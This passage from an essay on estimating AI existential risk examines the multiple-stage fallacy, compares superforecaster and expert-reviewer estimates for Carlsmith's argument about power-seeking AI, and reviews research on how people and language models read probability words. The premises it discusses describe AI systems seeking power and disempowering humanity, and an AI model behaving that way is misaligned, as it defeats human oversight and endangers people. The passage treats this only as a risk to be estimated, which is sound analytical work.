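People also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. If an outcome with a 90% chance is split into ten equally likely stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 99%. Someone who refuses to go above 90% for any stage will end up with at most 35% overall. Each added stage lowers that limit, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

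The remaining error is ignoring routes to the outcome that skip one of the stages. The product leaves out their probability. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

Silver came to think 2% was too low, though Trump's victory doesn't by itself prove that, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. He had raised his estimate to 12% or 13% by early January, according to Fortune (2016), and in his post-mortem that May, quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he called 10% or 15% "entirely appropriate". Six stages at 70% each would have given 12%. Replacing his combined figure for the last two stages with the markets' 74%, and leaving the first four at 50% each, gives only 4.6%. Failing to update on the earlier stages therefore explains perhaps half of his error, and the rest must come from his estimates for the early stages.

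The method may not be the main cause of the error. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees with Silver's admission that he had not built a real statistical model and had "acted like a pundit", although the polling data had long pointed to Trump.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's worst example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. (Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that someone will be able to revive them.) In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered the charges one at a time.

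His probabilities were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He also looked for other routes to revival and found none that mattered. He gave thawing and repairing the body, instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, less than a 0.1% chance because the preserving chemicals are so toxic. He wanted cryonics to work, chose his threshold for signing up before he built the model, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

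Kaufman concedes more on the other points. His first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons. He later corrected this. He also agrees that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen, and considers this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated how hard it is to estimate each of Kaufman's probabilities as if the earlier steps had succeeded. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that happened, something must have gone unexpectedly well, and a likely explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. In that world, people would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman had to make this kind of adjustment for about 30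 probabilities, and the commenter doubted that he had managed it for all of them.

Kaufman still thinks the method is good. Businesses use it to predict what share of website visitors will buy something, by estimating the share who get past each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. He also points out that two supposed failures are too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts. But the business example is an easy case because a company can measure each step on thousands of customers, which nobody can do for the end of human control over AI.

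The chain rule is a theorem, so it gives the right answer whenever the numbers are right. Estimates go wrong when people treat optional stages as necessary, or give a later stage the probability it would have had without the earlier ones. Later defenders have made fun of the belief that the rule itself is false, calling it the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

### Errors in the other direction

People also misjudge chains of probabilities when they estimate them without multiplying. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 48%, compared with 50% for the single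 draw. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance of winning. These differences are small, so the choices are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size. People seem to start from the probability of one step and adjust too little, so they overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will.

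Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, but the invasion gave forecasters a reason to expect the break. A forecaster who judges a vivid AI scenario as a whole could easily make the same mistake, and multiplying the conditional probabilities of its premises is a good way to catch it.

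Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account, support theory, in 1994. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, *s*(A), and the judged probability of A against its alternative B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

People tend to judge an event more likely when its description is broken into parts. In one study, people estimated that 58% of deaths were from natural causes, on average. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%.

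This explains how a list of premises can make a catastrophe look less likely. Every premise that must be true for the catastrophe is also a way for it not to happen, so the list unpacks safety. Suppose catastrophe has a support of 1 and safety a support of 4, so the judged risk is 20%. With no change in the facts, unpacking safety could raise its support to 6 and lower the judged risk to 14%, while unpacking catastrophe into many separate routes could instead raise its support to 1.5 and the judged risk to 27%.

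The opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy is to add up probabilities that are each too high. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. The total is 10%. Someone who feels that no reasonable estimate can be below 3% will assign 3% to each route and get 30%. People seldom write out this sum. More often, they say that the case for doom "is disjunctive" and leave readers to imagine a large total.

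Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gives the example of surviving a century with superintelligent AI. Humanity has to survive every one of the hundred years, so a catastrophe in any year is enough for extinction. If a forecaster casually assigns each year a 99% chance of survival, the chance of extinction over the century comes to 63%.

Harms was responding to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated the risk of extinction or loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. That figure comes from five ways things could go well, with probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that he had conditioned explicitly, and that people also make mistakes by forgetting to multiply. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thinks that saying "this is conditional" doesn't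 guarantee that someone has updated far enough. He also names dangers that the five stages handle poorly, such as a single rogue system doing great harm in a world where most systems are safe.

### Carlsmith's worries about his own method

Carlsmith knew of the dispute when he wrote his 2021 report, and he lists three worries about his method. People may find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, so they treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the final estimate. And the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises are false.

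He accepts the last point and treats his result as a lower bound, since someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He replies to the other two that short arguments and direct forecasts have the opposite fault of hiding conditions. Some events do need many conditions, and a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

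In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of MIRI gives the three steps of Carlsmith's shorter version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. These multiply to 77%, which he suspects is still too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. He says shortening the argument helps only in the sense that flipping three coins instead of six raises the chance of all heads from about 1.5% to 12.5%. He would prefer that Carlsmith compare a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival, which lists everything that has to go right.

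Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival requires everything on such a list. Humanity might survive even if AGI arrives soon, or even with a fairly mediocre research community if the problem is easy. He also thought that some arguments are more conjunctive than others. For example, the multiple-stage fallacy is no reason to raise one's probability of winning the lottery and being struck by lightning on the same day.

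They come closest to agreement on correlation. Carlsmith thinks how soon AGI arrives has little to do with how hard it is to make safe. But if the first few premises came true, he would have reason to think Yudkowsky had been right about AI in general, and so to trust him more about the later ones.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment's survey can be used to compare estimates made by multiplying conditional probabilities with estimates given directly. The FTX Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed, with a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI, reviewed Carlsmith's report separately and gave their answers in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them and they could challenge one another. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment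 took the median of everyone's final forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking with over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
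| Product | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Direct answer for the whole | | 0.3% | 1% |

In May 2023 the direct answer was about five times the product of the medians, as expected under the multiple-stage fallacy. But in September 2022 the product was about three times the direct answer. The gap is poor evidence for the fallacy, because a product of medians can be too high or too low.

Multiplying the median estimates for each premise can give a very different result from the median estimate for their conjunction, even if no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two premises. One gives 90% and 30%, and another gives 30% and 90%, so both put the conjunction at 27%. If the third gives 30% to both premises, the medians are 30% and 30%, which multiply to 9%. If the third gives 90% to both, the medians multiply to 81%. The median estimate for the conjunction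 is 27% in both cases.

A better test compares each person's overall answer with the product of their six premise probabilities. In the 2022 round, 18 of the superforecasters gave a usable number for the whole argument, and for 12 of them it was roughly the product. Those 12 had probably just multiplied, so their overall answers aren't an independent check. Two others gave overall answers far above their products. One gave premises that multiply to 0.007% but an overall risk of 5%, and the other gave premises that multiply to 0.4% but an overall risk of 15%. Both look like cases of the fallacy, although they may have had routes outside the six premises in mind. The survey had prompted the forecasters to notice such gaps by asking whether their multiplied and direct estimates differed.

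The superforecasters also answered a question that suits Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case better than Carlsmith's premises do. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they estimated a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. That is about 20 times the 0.29% from multiplying their medians for the last four premises. The later date must explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. With 6% as the superforecasters' baseline, they differ from Carlsmith's 9.88% by a factor of 1.6 instead of 34.

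Carlsmith says in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the results changed his view somewhat, but not much. He was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on such long-range questions, and did not find their written arguments very persuasive. He was least inclined to defer to them on the last premise, which he regards as largely a matter of ethics. Replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

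### The expert reviewers

Twelve other people reviewed Carlsmith's report, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall probability, 0.00002%, and Soares gave the highest, more than 77%, which is nearly four million times as large. The middle of the group lies between 2% and 3.5%, not far below Carlsmith's 5%.

Much of this spread comes from two premises, difficulty and disempowerment. Thorstad gave them probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave them 75% and 95%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say language agents make these two premises "very substantially" less likely. Kokotajlo was also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%.

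Of the 15 correlations between reviewers' answers on pairs of premises, 13 are positive, so a reviewer who was pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about the others. A dozen reviewers are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if each reviewer's general outlook influenced every answer. In that case, an optimist who sees the early premises come true should doubt the outlook that also influenced their answers about the later ones.

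### Cutting a premise that was already wrong

If a baseline is off by some factor, dividing it by a fixed number leaves the result off by the same factor. The table applies both conventions to several people's baselines. Except for the superforecasters' direct answer, each baseline is the product of the probabilities that person gave to the last four premises.

| Source of the baseline | Baseline | First mapping | Second mapping |
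|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 63% | 0.31% | 11.8% |
| Eli Lifland, a forecaster | 51% | 0.26% | 9.6% |
| Carlsmith | 9.88% | 0.049% | 1.85% |
| Superforecasters, asked directly | 6% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Garfinkel | 1.7% | 0.008% | 0.32% |
| Thorstad | 0.00015% | 0.0000007% | 0.00003% |

Kokotajlo's baseline is 37 times Garfinkel's, which is almost exactly the factor by which the two mappings differ. Applying the first mapping to Kokotajlo's baseline and the second to Garfinkel's therefore gives nearly the same risk, about 0.3%. Someone who sees only the final figures would miss the disagreement about both the danger and the meaning of the words.

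Errors in the baseline also multiply with errors in the factors. Suppose the right probabilities for the last four premises were 60%, 80%, 60% and 95%, which multiply to 27%, and "very substantial" should have meant a factor of five. With "moderate" still a factor of two, the remaining risk would be 27% divided by 50 (5 × 5 × 2), or about 0.55%. The first mapping's 0.049% would then be too low by a factor of 11, the product of a 2.8-fold error from the premises and a 4-fold error from the reading of "very substantial".

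If a verbal claim of risk reduction describes evidence, and so divides the odds, it can enlarge an error in a premise. Someone who avoids high numbers might give 40% to a premise that deserves 80%. Dividing both probabilities by ten gives 8% and 4%, which still differ by a factor of two, but dividing both odds by ten gives 29% and 6%, which differ by a factor of nearly five.

The grades also have to be conditional. The disempowerment grade applies only if the difficulty and power-seeking premises have come true despite language agents. A reader who had seen that happen would probably trust readable plans less than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did in 2023. If the disempowerment factor were three instead of ten, the first mapping's total reduction would fall from a factor of 200 to a factor of 60.

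Routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out distort the estimated reduction most, because the reductions may not apply to them. Suppose these routes add two percentage points to the risk given AGI, and language agents do nothing to prevent them. The baseline rises only from 9.88% to 11.88%, but the risk left after the first mapping rises from 0.05% to 2.05%, so the total reduction falls from a factor of 200 to a factor of 5.8.

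## What people take words of size and likelihood to mean

People often disagree about what words like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's grades mean. Most of the experiments are about words for how likely something is. Fewer are relevant to words for how much a probability has changed, such as "very substantially".

### Kent and "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its satellite states was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was jolted, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

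Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had gone over the wording together, what probability they had taken it to mean. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In odds, that is from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16, which is as large as the whole change the first mapping makes to the difficulty premise.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to draw up a fixed scale. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but soon decided that they had started "from the wrong end". The evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and readers could not have inferred them from the words. On the second attempt they started with the numbers and allowed only five grades.

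| Phrase | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worked in the order that Kent and Foster gave up, choosing the words first and looking for numbers afterwards.

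Kent also wanted writers to stop putting adjectives in front of "possible", or writing phrases like "serious possibility", because he reserved the word for events whose chances nobody could estimate. Even he did not keep exactly to his chart. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% on the chart, but in his note to readers he puts "unlikely" at about one in four.

The chart never became official. Some colleagues pinned it to their office walls and others laughed at it. The opponents Kent calls "poets" thought that writers on such speculative matters could convey only a general impression. He could not answer their other argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. A survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, another article from the CIA's files, found general agreement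 on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

Such misreadings can have serious consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected people to understand this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he authorised the invasion.

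### The climate panel's terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, publishes a scale of the kind Kent wanted. In its reports "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these terms as the panel intends.

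The 223 volunteers came from the University of Illinois community, and 60% of them were students. Each read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of them with the probability word changed. For each sentence the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the panel had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it.

One group of volunteers had no guidance, and a second could open the official key at any time by clicking a button. The rest saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence, which was the official range for some and a narrower one within it for others.

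| Term and official range | Readers whose whole range fit, without the key | With the key | Median best estimate, words alone | Median, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 3.1% | 6.0% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 7.7% | 16.4% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9.2% | 23.9% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 4.6% | 7.5% | 33% | 17% |

(The "words alone" column combines the group without guidance and the group with the key.)

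The test in the middle columns is strict because a reader's lowest and highest values both had to lie inside the official range. Best estimates fell inside the range more often, but 53% were still outside it when the text contained only words. A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers erred towards the middle of the scale, and their errors were not consistently related to their age, sex or opinions about the climate.

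Giving readers a key to the official ranges helped only a little. Printing the range beside the words helped more, cutting the share of best estimates that fell outside it from 53% to 41%. Even then, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%, although the sentence gave the range as below 10%.

In a conference paper also called *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) describes a larger survey in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples. In every sample, people read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and adding numbers again brought their readings closer to the official ranges.

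Part of the trouble is that the panel's ranges do not match ordinary usage. Budescu's team therefore asked people what the four phrases meant to them in daily life. The team used the American answers to work out the ranges that would satisfy the most people, then checked those ranges against the answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of readings fit the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones, so even ranges chosen to match people's usage failed to fit most readings. A convention for "very substantial" could easily do no better, even with a well-chosen factor.

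Group averages vary less than individual readings. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average meanings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. Most averages differed only modestly from study to study. The exception was "possible", which ranged from 17% to 89% with an average of 42%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt. An average is useful for writing to a large audience, but much less useful for working out what two particular philosophers meant.

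### What shifts a reading

The probability people take a word to mean depends partly on the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen anyway. In a 1986 study by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, people gave higher probabilities to a phrase when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. Snow that is "likely" in January seems more probable than snow that is "likely" in October.

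Readers who want to know what will happen can reasonably let their own beliefs affect the number they attach to a speaker's word, since the word is only part of the evidence. But when they want to know what the speaker thinks, this can lead to double counting. Someone who already considers an AI catastrophe very improbable may take a writer's "unlikely" to mean 2%, then treat that 2% as independent support for their own view.

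People also tend to read a phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is very bad. Budescu and colleagues mention research by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag in which the people who chose the words and the people who read them understood them differently. Human extinction is both unprecedented and as severe as an outcome can be, so the base rate would lower a reader's estimate while the severity would raise it, and it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

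A phrase can also draw attention to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't. "There is some chance that the treatment will help" draws attention to success, and "it is doubtful that the treatment will help" to failure, even if the speaker would put the chance of success at 30% in both cases. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment after a hopeful phrase, although they translated the two kinds of phrase into similar numbers. Similarly, "the risk has fallen very substantially" draws attention to safety and "a one in fifty risk remains" to danger, though both could describe the result of the second mapping.

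The climate experiment shows a related asymmetry. The median for "very likely" was 86%, so the median for "very unlikely" would be 14% if the terms were mirror images, but it was 33%. Confusing sentences could explain some of the difference. Three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained another "not" (it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent"), and a reader who lost track of the negatives would give far too high a number. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain all of it.

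### Words for a level and words for a change

A reader who knows what "unlikely" means can write down a probability. For "moderately reduced", the reader also needs to know the baseline, because the phrase describes a change in risk rather than a level. Depending on the baseline, a risk can be unlikely after a slight reduction or still likely after a very substantial one.

Kent, Budescu and colleagues, and Mosteller and Youtz studied words for levels of likelihood. Neither they nor the researchers who ran the adverb studies described below asked people what factor "very substantial reduction" stands for. A simple, direct test would be to tell people that a 40% risk had fallen "very substantially", ask them for the new risk, and repeat the question with other baselines, outcomes and words. Official scales in medicine and forensic science do attach sizes to words like these, but they prescribe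 how people should use the words, and the climate experiment shows that readers' interpretations can differ widely from such a scale.

The studies of levels give some indirect evidence. When someone changes their description of an event from "unlikely" to "very unlikely", the two phrases imply a reduction factor. The table below gives the factor calculated from each source.

| Source | Change in wording | Change in probability | Reduction factor |
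|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | "probably not" to "almost certainly not" | 30% to 7% | 4.3 |
| IPCC, upper limits | "unlikely" to "very unlikely" | 33% to 10% | 3.3 |
| IPCC, upper limits | "very unlikely" to "exceptionally unlikely" | 10% to 1% | 10 |
| Mosteller and Youtz | any low term to the same term with "very" | halved | 2 |
| Budescu and colleagues, numbers beside words | "unlikely" to "very unlikely" | 24% to 17% | 1.4 |
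| Budescu and colleagues, words alone | "unlikely" to "very unlikely" | 33% to 33% | 1 |

The factor of 2 comes from a rule that Mosteller and Youtz found to fit their averages fairly well. Adding "very" halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. If "unlikely" is 20%, "very unlikely" is 10%, and if "likely" is 70%, "very likely" is 85%.

The steps between grades are larger on the official scales than readers take them to be. Someone who writes scales may think of one grade down as dividing by three, four or ten, while a typical reader takes it to mean a factor of two or less. If words for changes work the same way, the halving convention is closer to how people would read Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's grades. That is a guess from related evidence, because a "very substantial" reduction need not mean a drop of one grade.

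### How much "very" adds

Psychologists have also tried to measure adverbs directly. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some adverbs multiply the value of the adjective that follows. He developed the idea in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959), an experiment that Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, describe in detail. People rated phrases such as "extremely lovable" on a scale from unfavourable to favourable. With 10 adverbs and 15 adjectives, the ratings closely followed the formula

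*x* = *c* × *s* + *K*,

where *s* is the value of the adjective, *c* is the multiplier for the adverb, and *K* corrects for the arbitrary zero of the rating scale.

The linguist Rick Nouwen lists the results in *Vacuity in models of intensification*. An adjective on its own has a multiplier of 1. "Slightly" has 0.555, "rather" 0.846, "quite" 1.042, "very" 1.317 and "extremely" 1.593. "Good" has a value of 1.078, so "very good" comes to 1.317 × 1.078, or about 1.42, before adding *K*. The formula also explains why "unusually average" sounds odd. "Average" has a value close to zero, so multiplying it changes very little.

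Cliff's multiplier of 1.317 for "very" comes from a scale of favourableness, so how much "very" adds to a "substantial" reduction in risk depends on how we apply the multiplier to risk. Suppose a "substantial" reduction is a halving. If "very" multiplies the percentage cut, 50% becomes 66%, a factor of 2.9. If it multiplies the logarithm of the factor, the result is 2<sup>1.317</sup>, or about 2.5. The percentage version fails for large cuts, since a cut of 80% would become a cut of 105%. On the logarithmic version, if "very substantial" meant a factor of 10, "substantial" alone would have to mean a factor of 5.7, which is most of the reduction.

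Later experiments cast doubt on whether "very" has a fixed multiplier. Nouwen cites survey data on how many days a week people are satisfied with life. People who were asked both questions said they were satisfied 3.92 days a week and *very* satisfied 2.17 days, on average. But people who saw only the question with "very" answered 3.68, almost the same as for plain "satisfied". The pattern was the same for dissatisfaction, with 1.51 days for the plain word, 0.76 for "very" when people saw both questions, and 1.48 when they saw only "very".

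Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh (1995, *Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers*) note that earlier research often found little effect when different people saw the different wordings. They found that even when the same person sees both, the differences do not fit Cliff's formula.

One explanation is that "very" has no strengthening meaning of its own. Listeners assume that the speaker had a reason to add it, so they infer a higher threshold than for the plain adjective. Nouwen doubts that this is the full explanation and thinks that common intensifiers also raise the threshold somewhat by convention. On either view, the alternatives a reader has in mind affect how strong the word seems.

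The 2023 paper presents its two grades together, so its readers see "very substantial" next to "moderate" and place them well apart. Someone who reads only "very substantially reduces" in a summary has nothing to compare it with, and may take it to mean about the same as "substantially reduces".

Hersh and Caramazza question the assumption that a phrase stands for a single point. In their experiments, people judged whether phrases such as "very small" and "sort of large" applied to squares of different sizes. The results fitted a model in which a phrase applies fully to some sizes, partly to others and not at all to the rest, with no sharp boundary. Measuring a square more exactly doesn't settle whether it is "sort of large". Similarly, a writer who says "very substantial" may have no exact factor in mind. A range such as "between 3 and 10" might describe the writer's meaning better than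 either 2 or 10.

### What rounding to words costs

Even if a reader knew exactly which range each word stood for, the word would hold less information than the number behind it. Friedman and colleagues measured how much this loss matters, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a set of forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

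The forecasters had given their answers as percentages. Friedman and colleagues rounded each percentage to the middle of a category, as if the forecaster had used a word, and compared accuracy before and after rounding. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

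| Average increase in the error score | Seven official intelligence terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters lose the most from rounding because many of their forecasts are both confident and right. A 2% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three categories, raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times as high. Medians are less sensitive to such cases, but the superforecasters' median loss was still 55% with three categories.

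For most forecasters, though, using seven well-chosen terms instead of numbers reduced accuracy by less than 1%, so the study doesn't show that words are always much worse. But the method assumes that the reader takes each word to mean the middle of its category. Kent's colleagues and the readers of the climate reports did not, so the loss in real communication is probably larger.

The study also has limits that matter for AI risk. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, while Carlsmith's premises concern the coming decades. The forecasters were also volunteers, and they never chose between words and numbers.

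Scales of words work especially badly for small probabilities. The lowest of seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, and any probability in it is rounded to 7%. Carlsmith's baseline of 9.88%, the second mapping's 1.85% and the first mapping's 0.049% all fall into that category, so the scale would show no reduction at all. The climate panel's scale is slightly better, since the first two figures are "very unlikely" and the last is "exceptionally unlikely", but it still doesn't show the fivefold reduction from 9.88% to 1.85%. Describing a change in a small risk therefore requires either numbers or words for the change itself.

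### False precision

Many intelligence analysts distrust numbers because they think numbers make estimates look better informed than they are. Friedman and colleagues quote a textbook by Mark Lowenthal, who asks what separates a six in ten chance from a seven in ten chance "beyond greater conviction". They also quote the National Intelligence Council, which said in 2007 that exact figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Another worry is that numbers encourage overconfident analysts to give extreme probabilities, in which case rounding would improve their forecasts.

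In the tournament, which covered short-range political questions, rounding made forecasts worse on average for every group, including untrained people working alone, so the differences between the numbers contained real information. But the objection has some support for the most extreme forecasts. Among all forecasters, rounding forecasts below 14% or above 86% to the middle of their category improved the median score by 0.5%, and by 7.5% on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more severely. Rounding made superforecasters' extreme forecasts worse. So a figure like 0.05% deserves more suspicion than one like 30%, unless the forecaster has an unusually good record.

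Forecasters in the tournament could use any whole percentage, but about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five percentage points. The study therefore does not justify the decimals in 9.88%, which are useful for checking arithmetic but more precise than anyone's judgement. Separately, some philosophers object to giving any number at all when ignorance is deep enough.

Writers can address the complaint about digits by giving a range, without returning to words alone. Kent wrote "give or take" beside every figure on his chart, and Budescu and colleagues recommend printing a range beside each term and narrowing it when the evidence is good. Readers notice the width of the range. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw the narrower ranges took "very likely" to cover 11 percentage points on average, compared with 23 for those who saw the official range. The same format would suit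 a reduction. For example, "very substantially (by a factor of 3 to 10)" shows the writer's uncertainty and stops readers from supplying their own factor.

Words are still useful because speakers can rarely calculate an exact probability, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* points out that verbal expressions let them convey roughly how confident they are. But *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) observes that people often ignore the numerical translations that accompany reports, so adding a glossary does not make up for the vagueness of words.

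### Language models as readers

People now ask language models to summarise reports and put figures on vague claims, so it matters how the models interpret these words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models turned probability phrases into numbers in roughly the way people do. But the models' own assessments of whether a statement was true distorted their answers. If a speaker calls something "likely" and the model assesses it as false, the model tends to give a lower number for what the speaker meant. People make the same kind of error, but it was substantially larger in the models.

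A model that rates the case for language agents as weak might therefore understate the reduction that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind, and a model that rates it as strong might overstate it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tests probability words without a speaker or statement to try to remove this influence. That is a sensible way to find out what a model takes a word to mean, but it doesn't show how the model will read the word in a real report, where the word is always part of a statement that the model may rate as more or less plausible.

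Another comparison, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), examines how models diverge from people, using a table of human meanings compiled from several older studies. One of those studies gives "likely" a mean of 72%. In another, the middle half of answers ran from 55% to 85%, which the table's compilers reduced to the midpoint, 70%. They then took weighted averages to give each phrase a single number.

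Such a table is convenient for scoring a model, but it leaves out the disagreement between people. A model that always answered 70% for "likely" would match the average almost exactly and still misread a speaker who meant 55% or 85%. People also disagree about "possible", though studies differ on how much. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* lists it among five expressions whose readings overlap enough to serve in a standard scale, whereas Mosteller and Youtz found that people differed most on it.

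These comparisons, like most of the research on human readers, concern words for levels, such as "likely". A model will give a factor for "very substantially reduced" if asked, but its agreement with people about "likely" is no evidence that the factor is what the writer meant. It is safer to have the model list several possible factors and show how the final risk changes with each.

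## Scales that fix words to factors in medicine, forensic science and engineering

Several professions have agreed on numbers for words like "moderate" and "large". They needed these numbers because a doctor reading a guideline or a judge hearing a shoeprint expert must act on someone else's wording. But their scales measure different things, so a number from one field does not apply directly in another.

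### Large effects in medicine

Writers of medical guidelines use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in the evidence for a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, which compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not, starts at low because the two groups may differ in other ways.

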